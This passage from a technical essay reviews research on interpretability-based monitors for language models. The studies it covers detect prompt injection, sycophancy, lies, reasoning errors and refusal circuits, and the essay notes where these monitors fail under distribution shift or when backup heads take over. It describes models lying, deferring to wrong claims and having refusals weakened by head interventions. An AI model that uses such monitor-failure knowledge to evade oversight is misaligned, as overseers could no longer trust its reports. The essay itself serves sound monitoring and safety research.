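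Control probes don't catch a probe that has learned the wrong thing. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found such a case in 2025 while building a detector for harmful requests. Their harmful examples were all instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions, so a feature for question marks was among those that best separated the two sets. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with question marks as well as with harm, so the control would have scored about 0.5 and would not have revealed the problem. Other checks can find this sort of problem, such as inspecting the examples with the highest scores or training a classifier on the text alone.

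### A behaviour that could be monitored but not localised

Sometimes there is no circuit to build a monitor on. Li and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-14B on 398 multiple-choice questions with prompts stating that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. The model chose the endorsed answer on 112 of them. It had answered 48 of those 112 correctly without the hint, so the hint was the likely cause of those 48 errors.

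They then ran seven activation-patching tests to look for a compact site where the hint takes effect. Each test copied activations from the run without the hint into the run with it, and measured

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

where m is the gap between the logits of the correct answer and the hinted one. R is 1 if the patch fully restores the model's original preference and 0 if it does nothing. A site that carries the effect of the hint should have a higher R on questions where the hint changed the answer than on matched questions where it didn't. An initial scan found sites like this, but the difference disappeared when Li and colleagues patched the selected sites, and again when they ran a held-out test.

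Detecting the behaviour was easy, though. A monitor based on GPT-5.4 read the question, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, and classified all 22 cases in a balanced test set correctly. Li and colleagues describe the behaviour as "monitorable but not compactly localized under the tested methods".

A monitor can therefore be useful even if no one has found a circuit. But this was an easy test, because a rule that checked only the final answer also got all 22 right, and in deployment there is usually no correct answer to compare with. The monitor also worked from text, so we can't infer from its success whether the activations contain a readable signal. Failing to find a compact site doesn't prove that there is none, either. Li and colleagues mention that their methods may have been too limited, and that the way they calculated R makes the negative differences hard to interpret.

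### A monitor that tracks attention

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material the model is processing, such as an email, hoping the model will obey it instead of the user. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) observed that certain attention heads normally attend to the user's instruction but shift to the planted one during an attack. Types of attack that succeeded more often drew more attention away from the original instruction.

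Their monitor measures this directly. For each head, A(I) is the share of attention that the last token of the prompt gives to the user's instruction. The monitor averages A(I) over a few selected heads and flags the input if the average is too low. To select the heads, Hung and colleagues used 30 harmless sentences and the same 30 with a simple attack appended. They kept a head if

μ_normal − kσ_normal > μ_attack + kσ_attack

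where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of A(I), and k = 4. A head that averages 0.60 on normal inputs (σ = 0.03) and 0.20 on attacks (σ = 0.05) passes, since 0.48 is greater than 0.40.

In Llama-3-8B, this rule keeps about three of the 1,024 heads (0.3%). On deepset's public set of injection attacks, using only those heads gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 when averaging over all heads. Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the monitor scored at least 0.97 on this dataset and 0.99 on another. Two text classifiers trained on large amounts of injection data each did well on one dataset and much worse on the other.

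The rule selects heads for how well they signal an attack and doesn't test whether they cause the model to obey, so this result is weaker evidence for compact mechanisms than it looks. Hung and colleagues also concluded that the same heads would work across datasets, which turned out to be only partly true.

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, repeated the test with the same five models. The average AUROC on the deepset data was again 0.97. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the attacks are embedded in long, structured tool results such as bank records, it was 0.57. Choosing the heads using AgentDojo's training data raised this only to 0.62. In the one model they examined closely, 42% of heads paid *more* attention to the user's instruction during these attacks, and the selection rule discards all such heads.

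Kawasaki and Lee therefore tried a version that uses every head, with a positive or negative weight for each. The weight is essentially the difference between the head's average score on attacks and its average score on harmless inputs, divided by the score's variance. They also trained an ordinary probe on the last layer's activations at the final token. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models and four datasets.

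| What the monitor reads | Tested on the dataset it was trained on | Tested on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, equal weights (Attention Tracker) | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| All heads, individual weights | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Last layer, linear probe | 0.94 | 0.58 |

The ordinary probe performed best on familiar data but close to chance on unfamiliar data, while the attention monitors' performance fell much less. This doesn't show that a circuit helped, since the monitor that transferred best uses all the heads. The probe may also have been reading from a poor place in the model. Smith and colleagues got their most reliable results from a middle layer, though on a different task and model.

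A simpler explanation is that the attention monitors have fewer quantities to fit. When Kawasaki and Lee let the weighted version learn correlations between heads as well, its average AUROC on unfamiliar datasets fell from about 0.84 to 0.62. However, they tried this with only one model and one training set. The AgentDojo figures are also uncertain because they come from 51 examples.

Storing the attention weights also raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes on inputs of 2,048 tokens, compared with 2.2 gigabytes for the probe. Kawasaki and Lee expect that keeping only the last token's weights would reduce this.

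### A monitor that traces the computation

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, came closer to monitoring a circuit at work. They tried to detect mistaken steps in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They replaced each MLP block with a transcoder, a substitute network that imitates the block using a few active features. For every reasoning step, they traced backwards from the output to find which features and tokens had influenced it. They summarised this graph of influences as numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely they were connected. A classifier used these numbers to predict whether the step was wrong.

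| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method | Linear probe | Graph classifier trained on another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| School maths problems | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

These are AUROCs, and the last column gives the better of the two classifiers trained on a different task. The graph classifier outperformed every alternative on tasks it was trained on, by a wide margin on arithmetic. It lost most of that advantage on other tasks, and on arithmetic and school maths it did worse than a simple score based on the output logits. Training on all three tasks together restored performance on those two (0.91 and 0.71), so one classifier can learn several kinds of error if its training data includes them.

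The graph's shape may also contribute little. On arithmetic, removing the features that describe how the graph is connected lowered the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.91. Removing the statistics on individual units' activity and influence lowered it to 0.88.

There is some causal evidence that the classifier responds to real faults. In one example, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), and after working out that 5 + 9 = 14 it multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged the step, and Zhao and colleagues traced the warning to an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by amplifying a feature that was not active enough. However, two repaired examples don't show that the classifier's score is reliable. At a threshold that catches 95% of errors,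 it flags 37% of correct arithmetic steps and 80% of correct steps in school maths. Zhao and colleagues also consider the method to require too much computation for use as a practical verifier.

### Sparse features against a plain probe

Sparse features were supposed to offer the benefits of a mechanism with less effort. Smith and colleagues expected a probe on a few interpretable features to generalise better than one on a whole layer, because it would be less able to fit accidental patterns. They tested this on requests with harmful intent, using Gemma 2 9B. The training data included some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The shifted test data came from other datasets and used jailbreaks absent from the training data.

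The plain probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on shifted data. The best single sparse feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes on around 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the plain probe after the shift, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. This was partly because the sparse autoencoder had discarded relevant information. When they trained a plain probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, its AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on shifted data.

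The comparison was slightly unfair to sparse features, which had helped expose the question-mark problem. If that problem hadn't been corrected, the plain probe might have learned to rely on question marks. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could detect such flaws too. They also found that combining sparse-feature probes with ordinary ones didn't consistently beat combining ordinary methods alone. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* points to a possible reason. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance.

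We shouldn't expect plain probes to score near-perfectly on every behaviour. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested six kinds of probe on four kinds of lies told by a Mistral model. Average AUROCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.48. When the model falsely denied having dangerous knowledge, a standard linear probe scored around 0.14, so it usually scored the lie lower than the honest answer. Yet probes trained separately on each kind of lie, using activations at a follow-up question about deception, averaged 0.93. The activations contained the information needed to detect the lies, but probes trained on other kinds of lies learned the wrong direction. In the paper's separate experiments on Gemma 2 27B, sparse features performed about as well as whole-layer activations, so sparsity didn't solve the problem.

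### Whether a mechanism tells you where a detector will work

Failures like these motivate building monitors on mechanisms. Labels in a training set correlate with topic, phrasing and punctuation as well as with the behaviour, and a probe trained on them can't distinguish the correlations that will last. If a monitor reads a variable that the model uses to produce the behaviour, we have reason to expect the connection to hold across new topics and phrasings, at least while the model keeps using the same mechanism. Knowing the mechanism can also make the detector's failures predictable, as the bracket-counting circuit did for its model's mistakes.

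The strongest evidence for this view comes from Huang and colleagues. In one task, the model has to determine whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Their main method extracts an intermediate variable from the test question and transplants it into several other questions that the model answers correctly. If the outputs change as the known algorithm predicts, the model has probably computed the variable properly, and its answer to the test question is probably right. When they changed the currency format, this method had an AUROC of 0.86, while the model's confidence and a probe on the last token of the prompt each reached about 0.63. The transplant method was the best in 8 of 10 shifted settings.

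However, the method needs many runs of the model for each input, and someone must already know the mechanism. Researchers know little about the mechanism for MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, and without a shift the method was no better there than the model's confidence.

The opposing view is that only measured performance against simple baselines counts. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for the real goal, trying simple methods such as prompting and probing on it, and using something more complicated only if they fail. Its main argument is that researchers easily fool themselves, and it cites its own mistaken prediction about sparse probes. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also reports that sparse features repeatedly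 looked promising, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

The negative results on sparse features weaken confidence in plausible explanations of why a detector should generalise, because experienced researchers had such an explanation and it was wrong. The results don't directly refute the case for mechanisms, since a feature can be interpretable without being something the model uses to produce the behaviour. Smith and colleagues also suggest that sparse features may represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones, in which case using only a few features gives no protection against the accidental patterns.

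But a measurement covers only the shifts that someone has thought to test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions of lying, so it passes its benchmark but misses strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging work against baselines rewards whatever improves the metric, whether or not it produces understanding. That is a reasonable complaint about research priorities, but it carries less weight when someone is deciding whether to deploy a monitor, because a mechanism that neither improves detection nor helps predict the monitor's failures doesn't help with that decision.

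### The comparison that separates the two views

If the circuit helps, a monitor that reads it should beat a whole-layer probe on shifted data. A fair comparison trains both on the same labeled examples and tunes them equally, and the researcher chooses layers and settings without looking at the shifted data. It also includes a probe on as many randomly chosen heads as the circuit has, from similar layers, because the circuit monitor's advantage might come just from having fewer inputs.

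Suppose all three probes score 0.97 on familiar data, but on shifted data the circuit probe scores 0.90 and the whole-layer probe scores 0.80. If the random-heads probe scores 0.89 on the shifted data, almost all of the benefit comes from reading less, and finding the circuit was unnecessary. If it scores 0.78, the choice of heads matters.

None of the studies above ran this exact comparison on a harmful behaviour. Huang and colleagues came closest, applying the same type of probe to the activations that encode a causal variable and to the last token of the prompt. On the three tasks where these locations differ, averaging their results gives 0.92 for the causal-variable probe and 0.89 for the last-token probe on familiar data, and 0.81 and 0.70 across six shifted settings. This supports the idea that causal information helps most under a shift, but the tasks were about correct answers, and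 the comparison changed where the probe read without testing a set of heads against a whole layer.

The whole-layer probe is still the sensible starting point for someone who has found a circuit. A second probe trained on the circuit's heads takes little extra work, but it should replace the whole-layer probe only if it does better on shifted data. If it doesn't, the circuit may still help in choosing which layer and token to read, and in predicting which harmless inputs are most likely to cause false alarms.

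## Repeating the finding in the model that will be deployed

The fourth premise is that the finding holds in the deployed checkpoint. Researchers tend to look for circuits in models small enough to take apart easily. The deployed model may be a later fine-tune of the one they studied, a larger model from the same family, or a model from a different developer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that circuits differed between architectures in models with about a billion parameters. If that is still true at 70 billion parameters and above, every frontier model will need its own circuit analysis.

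Asking whether a finding replicates involves five separate questions. The ten heads from the earlier example, which seemed to make a model agree with false claims, can illustrate them.

- Positions: do the same heads rank highest in the new model?
- Directions: do they write the same vector into the residual stream?
- Causal effect: does ablating or patching them shift the model's logits by a similar amount, and the same way?
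- Generated behaviour: do the replies change, or only the logits?
- Detection accuracy: does a probe on these heads still separate real cases from harmless ones?

The first two questions have a literal answer only for checkpoints with a common ancestor. Fine-tuning leaves the numbering of heads intact, so head 7 in layer 22 is still the same head afterwards. Head numbers don't correspond between models trained separately, so a researcher can only check whether each model has some heads that do the same job.

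### Agreement with false claims in twelve models

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, provides evidence on all five questions for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The study covers twelve open models from five labs, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy prompts, a user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is right. In a second task, which Pandey calls lying, the model has to judge whether a statement about some other fact is true or false. The importance of a head for either task is

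importance = ‖o_wrong − o_right‖

where o_wrong and o_right are the head's average outputs when the claim is wrong and when it is right, and the bars denote the length of the difference.

Pandey took the top √N heads for each task in a model with N heads, so two unrelated rankings would share about one head. The actual overlap ranged from 40% (16 of 40 heads in Phi-4) to 87% (13 of 15 in Gemma-2-2B), with a median of 67%. The overlap replicates across models, with the same heads responding to false claims in both tasks, but each model has its own list of heads.

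This ranking measures how much a head's output differs between prompts, not the head's causal effect. Pandey therefore repeated the ranking in three smaller models by patching one head at a time. The two tasks still shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Directions replicated less well than positions. Pandey compared what each of the top 20 heads writes in the two tasks, and the average cosine ranged from 0.43 to 0.81 across six models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In five of the six, at least one head wrote in somewhat opposite directions. When users asked the models to agree with a matter of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads ranked highly again, but the overall direction was almost perpendicular to the one for factual errors (cosines below 0.14). A monitor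 that measures only how active these heads are could therefore respond to harmless disagreements about taste, while one that reads the direction might ignore them.

Zeroing the shared heads had opposite effects on sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, so someone relying on the Gemma result would have predicted the wrong direction for Qwen. In Gemma-2-2B, it raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the true-or-false questions barely moved, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore help that model resist sycophancy. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the corresponding heads lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points. Before the heads were zeroed, Qwen3-8B had agreed with every false claim and scored 50% on the true-or-false questions, which is what a model would score on a balanced test by always giving the same answer.

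In the largest models, the tests of sufficiency and necessity gave different results. To test sufficiency, Pandey patched the shared heads' activations from a prompt with a correct claim into a run with a false one, and measured how much of the gap between the two runs this closed. To test necessity, Pandey replaced the heads' outputs with their averages. The table gives the effects in percent.

| Model | Patching, shared heads | Patching, random heads | Ablation, shared heads | Ablation, random heads |
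|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.4 | 1.0 | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.1 | 0.7 | −5.2 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2 | −3.4 | −20.1 | −3.4 |

Sufficiency holds at 70 billion parameters in that the shared heads clearly beat random ones, but the score is only 0.13, where 1 means that the heads account for the whole difference. Necessity fails in both Llama models. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, since the 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B are about 1% of the total and other components may do the same thing. Redundancy would explain an effect close to zero, but it doesn't obviously explain one of −20%, which is well beyond the effect of removing random heads.

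Pandey also ablated every attention head and then restored the shared ones, starting with the most important. In Phi-4, restoring a single head out of 1,600 raised the rate of sycophancy from 1% to 41%. Restoring heads in Mistral-7B, the model that passed both tests in the table, moved its logits towards agreement but never made it agree with a false claim, however many were restored. A circuit can thus have a well-replicated effect on logits that is too small to change any reply.

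To measure detection, Pandey trained linear probes on the residual stream for the sycophancy task and tested them on the true-or-false task. The AUROC was 0.83 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.85 for Qwen3-8B and 0.84 for Mistral-7B, but 0.61 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model. It also depended heavily on the layer. In Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.67 at layer 14 and 0.83 at layer 22. Pandey presents the probes as a diagnostic tool for research rather than a deployable monitor, which would need "roughly 0.9 at low false-positive rate". If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.84 means that a threshold with a 1% false positive rate catches only about 18% of real cases.

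Another problem with using this probe as a sycophancy monitor is that its positive examples were prompts in which the user was wrong, whether or not the model then agreed. It therefore detects false claims by users, and most models correct at least some of those.

### What fine-tuning changes

The two Llama models in the table are a useful natural experiment because Meta built both on the same base weights and changed only the later training.

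| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with false claims | 39% | 3.5% |
| Heads shared between the two tasks | 57 of 72 | 51 of 72 |
| Rise in sycophancy after removing the sycophancy direction | 10.5 points | 27 points |

Sycophancy fell about tenfold, while the overlap between tasks hardly changed and the direction's causal effect grew. Pandey concludes that the new training left the model's signal for false claims in place and changed what the model does with it. The counts in the middle row are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they compare two tasks within one checkpoint and so don't establish that the 51 heads are among the 57.

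A controlled experiment also supports this. Pandey fine-tuned two small models on pairs of replies to discourage sycophancy, which fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. The probes' AUROC changed by less than 0.03. Fine-tuning on the same prompts with the preferences shuffled also made almost no difference to the probes. However, the Gemma experiment used layer 14, where the probe already worked poorly.

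The signal survives training that changes the behaviour, so a probe can keep working while more of its alarms become false. Suppose a probe detects users' false claims perfectly and raises an alarm at each one. Out of 1,000 false claims, Llama-3.1-70B agrees with 390, so 39% of the alarms are real cases of sycophancy. Llama-3.3-70B agrees with 35, so with the same probe only 3.5% are. A monitor could avoid this by also checking whether the reply agrees with the user, but it would then be using the circuit only to judge whether the claim is false.

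### Refusal in larger models

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) studied how models turn the recognition of a sensitive topic into a refusal. In the proposed circuit, a "gate" head reads the sensitive content and writes a signal, which several later "amplifier" heads strengthen. The main tests used 120 pairs of prompts, each with a sensitive prompt and a harmless one of the same form, such as a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 and one about the Berlin Wall in 1989.

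Frank ran a full analysis on Gemma-2-2B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-8B, which included switching off the gate and measuring whether the later heads contributed less to refusal. On nine other models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, Frank ran only the screening tests used to identify candidate heads. The screening results are evidence that such heads can be found in many models, but not that the same gate-and-amplifier mechanism operates in all twelve.

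Even in the full analyses, single heads had small effects. When Frank replaced the activation of the gate in Qwen3-8B with the one from the harmless prompt, this closed 1.1% of the gap between sensitive and harmless prompts. None of 10,000 runs that randomised the signs of the effects matched the gate's combined score for necessity and sufficiency, so the effect is unlikely to be noise. But this test covered only ten preselected heads out of 1,152.

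To compare models of different sizes, Frank used an intervention on one direction q in a head's output z:

z′ = z − 5(z·q)q

With a 1 in place of the 5, this would remove the part of z along q. With a 5, it reverses that part and makes it four times as large, so it is a stronger intervention than ablation. The measured effect is how much this raises the per-token log probability of the model's reply to the harmless prompt when that reply follows the sensitive prompt. In all four pairs of models from the same generation, the strongest head had less effect in the larger model.

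| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Ratio | Relative depth of the gate candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 1.015 | 0.129 | 8 | 50% → 90% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.137 | 0.105 | 1.3 | 47% → 88% |
| Phi-4, 3.8B and 14B | 1.422 | 0.083 | 17 | 33% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.906 | 0.016 | 57 | 89% → 99% |

For Phi-4, the intervention made each token of the reply about four times as probable in the smaller model but only 9% more probable in the larger one. The gate candidates also sat relatively deeper in each of the larger models, so anyone who scaled the layer number in proportion to model depth would have read the wrong layer.

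Four pairs out of four is suggestive, but size alone does not determine the effect. The strongest head in Llama-3.3-70B had an effect of 0.382, ten times that in Llama-3.2-3B, though these models are from different generations and so don't form a pair. The effects are also raw differences in log probability, so part of each ratio may reflect how large a gap the model already had between the two prompts. When Frank swapped activations between the prompts and expressed the result as a share of that gap, the leading candidate's effect shrank in three of the pairs but grew in Qwen3, from 1.1% to 3.2%. The measure is also indirect, since it tracks whether an answer about the Berlin Wall becomes more likely after a question about Tiananmen Square, not whether the model answers the question.

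For Phi-4-mini, Frank therefore had people judge actual replies. Two raters, who didn't know which intervention had produced which reply, agreed on 194 of 198. The untouched model refused in all 33 replies, and it still refused in 32 of 33 with an intervention on the gate head alone. Intervening on ten heads spread across several layers reduced refusals to 8 of 33. Intervening on an older group of 26 heads left 14 of 33, so using more heads didn't help, although the difference between 8 and 14 could easily be chance with so few replies. In Gemma-2-2B, a broad intervention on several bands of heads changed only one refusal out of 30, according to an automated check.

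Frank also checked whether the change in activations along the sensitive-content direction could predict which replies would change. Across all the interventions, this measure had a correlation of 0.43 with refusal. Within each type of intervention, the correlation was −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.38 to 0.22. The measure could distinguish strong interventions from weak ones, but there was no sign that it could identify the individual prompts whose replies would change, which a monitor has to do. The within-type estimate is imprecise because nearly all the replies came out the same way under three of the five interventions.

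The paper's claims have become more cautious. An earlier version described the mechanism as confirmed in nine models and reported three pairs of sizes. The later version covers twelve models, separates the three full analyses from the nine screens, and adds the Qwen2.5 pair and the human ratings. It no longer calls the intervention in the size comparison "ablation" or suggests that the gate sits deeper in larger models because they need more layers to recognise the content.

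### Redundancy and self-repair

A single head may matter less in a large model because other components do the same job. With redundancy, several components already supply the same signal, and the model needs only some of them. With self-repair, other components change their output after the head is ablated and partly compensate for its absence.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports self-repair in models recalling facts. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with such losses.

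The size of the repair is the head's direct contribution minus the drop caused by ablating it. Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.8. The rest of the model has made up for 1.2, or 60% of the head's contribution, so an ablation test would understate the head's importance by more than half. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for every attention head in several models. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete.

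The mechanism behind self-repair is sometimes known. In the Mary-and-John circuit, two heads partly counteract the heads that copy the right name, by lowering the logits of names the model is already about to produce. When a researcher ablates three of the main copying heads, these two have less to counteract, so they lower the right name's logit less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to them. Something similar may have happened in Qwen3-8B when Frank switched off the gate. Five of the six later heads contributed less to refusal, but the sixth contributed more, offsetting about 30% of their combined fall.

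A monitor can work well even if ablating the head it reads has little effect. If two heads are always active together when the behaviour occurs, and either is enough to produce it, then ablating one changes nothing, but reading one is enough to detect the behaviour. A weak effect is more worrying if the second head is a backup that stays inactive until something suppresses the first. A monitor on the first head would then look accurate in ordinary tests but miss the cases in which the backup takes over. A researcher can tell these situations apart by recording both heads on real cases, then recording the second again with the first ablated.

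Redundancy may not always grow with size. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three kinds of circuit in the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and argues that the design of the attention layers matters more than the number of parameters. Venkatesh found more concentrated and more stable circuits in Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention, where several heads share part of their computation, than in Pythia, which uses standard attention. Above a certain size, factual recall in Qwen2.5 narrowed to a single bottleneck. But the two families also differ in other ways, and Frank's largest drop, by a factor of 57, was in Qwen2.5 too. Concentration may depend on the behaviour as well as the architecture.

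The evidence on whole circuits is equally mixed. In the copying task studied by Makou and colleagues, the circuit made up 29% to 32% of all connections in a model with 70 million parameters, but only about 3% in one with 1.4 billion. A smaller share can still mean more connections, because the total number of connections grows much faster than the number of components. Li and Subramani studied models of up to 4 billion parameters and found circuits that were either consistent across inputs or specific to a task, but not both. They say larger models might have enough capacity to avoid this tradeoff.

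### The same curve without the same mechanism

A replication can reproduce a result's most striking graph even when a different process underlies it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model represented "rabbit" at the line break, before writing any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the planned word there and injected another, the ending changed. The same intervention at any other position had no effect, so a graph of effect against position had a single spike at the line break.

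*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested this in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using openly available transcoders. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the graph had a single spike. It was at the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyming word, or in one case one token earlier, and there was nothing at the line break. Random features also tended to have their largest effect at the last token, so the spike's location is weak evidence about planning. Any intervention there may simply have the most direct influence on the next word. The effect was large enough to change the text in only two of the seven combinations.

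These prompts may have left the model nothing to plan, since only the rhyming word was missing. Jacopin therefore intervened at the line break and let the model write the whole line. In one version of the test on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end was unaffected.

The transcoders might have missed the features that carry the plan, so Jacopin also used activation patching, which doesn't need features. The patch replaced the entire residual stream at the line break, in every layer, with the one from a poem that was identical except for the rhyme at the end of its third line. Of 1,260 lines, 11 switched to the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the patch (p = 0.12). The two poems' residual streams did differ at that point, so the line break carried information about the previous rhyme, but the model didn't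 use it to choose the next one. A probe there might well have detected the rhyme and seemed to confirm that the model was planning.

Jacopin presents this as a limit on where the original finding holds, not as a refutation. Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger, and related work on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters suggests that planning gets stronger with size. The patching test also used only Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely. This matters for a monitor because reproducing the curve in a second model doesn't show that the same position will carry the signal for the same reason.

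### Carrying a circuit over from a smaller model

If the full search is impractical in the deployed model, a circuit from a smaller related model might help narrow it. Some older work supports this. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues showed that circuit analysis was possible in a model with 70 billion parameters by recovering mechanisms Chinchilla uses to answer multiple-choice questions. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues found that similar algorithms recur across training checkpoints and model sizes, although the components that carry them out vary. Anyone reusing a small model's circuit would therefore need to identify the corresponding components in the large model.

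Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to learn the correspondence. Their method starts from a list s of importance scores, one for each head and MLP block in the small model, and multiplies it by a matrix W to predict the scores in the large one:

predicted scores = sW

To train W, they ran the large model with each component's activation set to a mixture of its values on a normal prompt and an altered one. The higher a component's predicted score, the closer its activation stayed to the normal value. They adjusted W to keep the model's output close to normal while preserving as few components as possible. This requires access to the large model's activations, but not a circuit search in that model.

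They judged a circuit by how much of the model's performance survives when only the circuit's top-scoring components keep their normal activations, averaged over circuit sizes. An untrained W scores about 0.25. The table shows their results for a multiple-choice task. The last column is recalculated from their rounded scores, with the untrained W's score subtracted from both circuits' scores.

| Small → large model | Transferred circuit | Circuit found directly | Recovery as reported | Recovery above the untrained W |
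|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B → 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B → 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B → 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

The method works impressively for the first pair, but partly because the comparison circuit, found directly in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, was so poor. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the transferred circuits are about as good as before in absolute terms but only half as good as what a direct search finds. For Qwen-2.5, transfer works barely better than it does with an untrained matrix. These results are the best of up to three ways of training W, so they are somewhat optimistic.

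Shao and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that matched components by type and relative depth. For the first Llama pair, it did no better than the untrained matrix on any of their six tasks. This result and the shifting depths in Frank's pairs are good reason not to assume that heads two-thirds of the way through a small model correspond to heads at the same relative depth in a large one. A transferred circuit can suggest which components to test first, but a monitor shouldn't depend on the circuit without a direct test in the target model.

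### What to rerun on the target checkpoint

For the ten heads that seemed to produce agreement with false claims, the work on the deployed checkpoint could go in this order.

1. Measure how often the behaviour occurs, using the system prompt and chat format that users will get. If the model agrees with 3.5% of false claims, as Llama-3.3-70B did, collecting 100 real cases takes nearly 2,900 prompts.
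2. Rank all the heads again instead of testing only the old ten. Use enough prompts, because Frank's leading candidate in Llama-3.2-3B moved from layer 13 to layer 27 when the number of prompt pairs rose from 16 to 120. If the deployed model is a fine-tune of the one studied, compare the two lists head by head.
3. Compare the directions that the heads write, using cosines. A high overlap in positions can be an artefact. Pandey excluded Gemma-3-27B from the analysis of individual heads because the heads in its first layer had outputs about 100 times larger than those in other layers. They dominated the ranking, even though the directions in the two tasks had almost nothing in common.
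4. Ablate and patch the heads as a group, with random groups of the same size as controls, and record the sign of the effect. If ablation does nothing, try groups that span several layers before deciding that the heads don't matter.
5. Generate replies with and without the intervention, and have people score a sample without knowing which is which.
6. Run the existing probe with its weights unchanged, then train a new one on the deployed checkpoint, and test both on held-out cases. Label the cases by what the model did, not by whether the user was wrong.

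The results of the last step matter most for the monitor. If the probe detects the behaviour but the causal tests fail, the probe may still be worth using as an ordinary probe, without the extra confidence the circuit was supposed to provide. If the causal tests succeed but neither probe detects the behaviour, the heads are useful for research, but there is no monitor to deploy.

Compute is a constraint for large models. In models with 32 billion parameters or more, Pandey patched the shared heads as a group, because a single sweep of individual heads would have taken more than 50 GPU-hours per model. Steps 2 to 4 and the probes also require access to the model's activations, so a company that uses someone else's model through a text-only interface can't run them and would have to rely on the developer's results for that exact checkpoint.

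## Testing the monitor on inputs unlike its training data

The fifth premise is that the monitor works on real traffic. Researchers often train a probe on matched prompts, which differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible. For a monitor of agreement with false claims, each pair might share a trivia question and a wrong answer from the user, with one reply that agrees and one that corrects the user. The probe then can't separate the two classes by topic or length, but both can still affect its score.

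To see how, suppose that an activation is roughly

x = zu + Lv + r

Here z is 1 if the model agrees with a false claim and 0 if it doesn't, L is how much longer the conversation is than those in the training set, u and v are the directions in which these two things move the activation, and r is everything else. Leaving out r, the probe's score is

score = z(w·u) + L(w·v) + b

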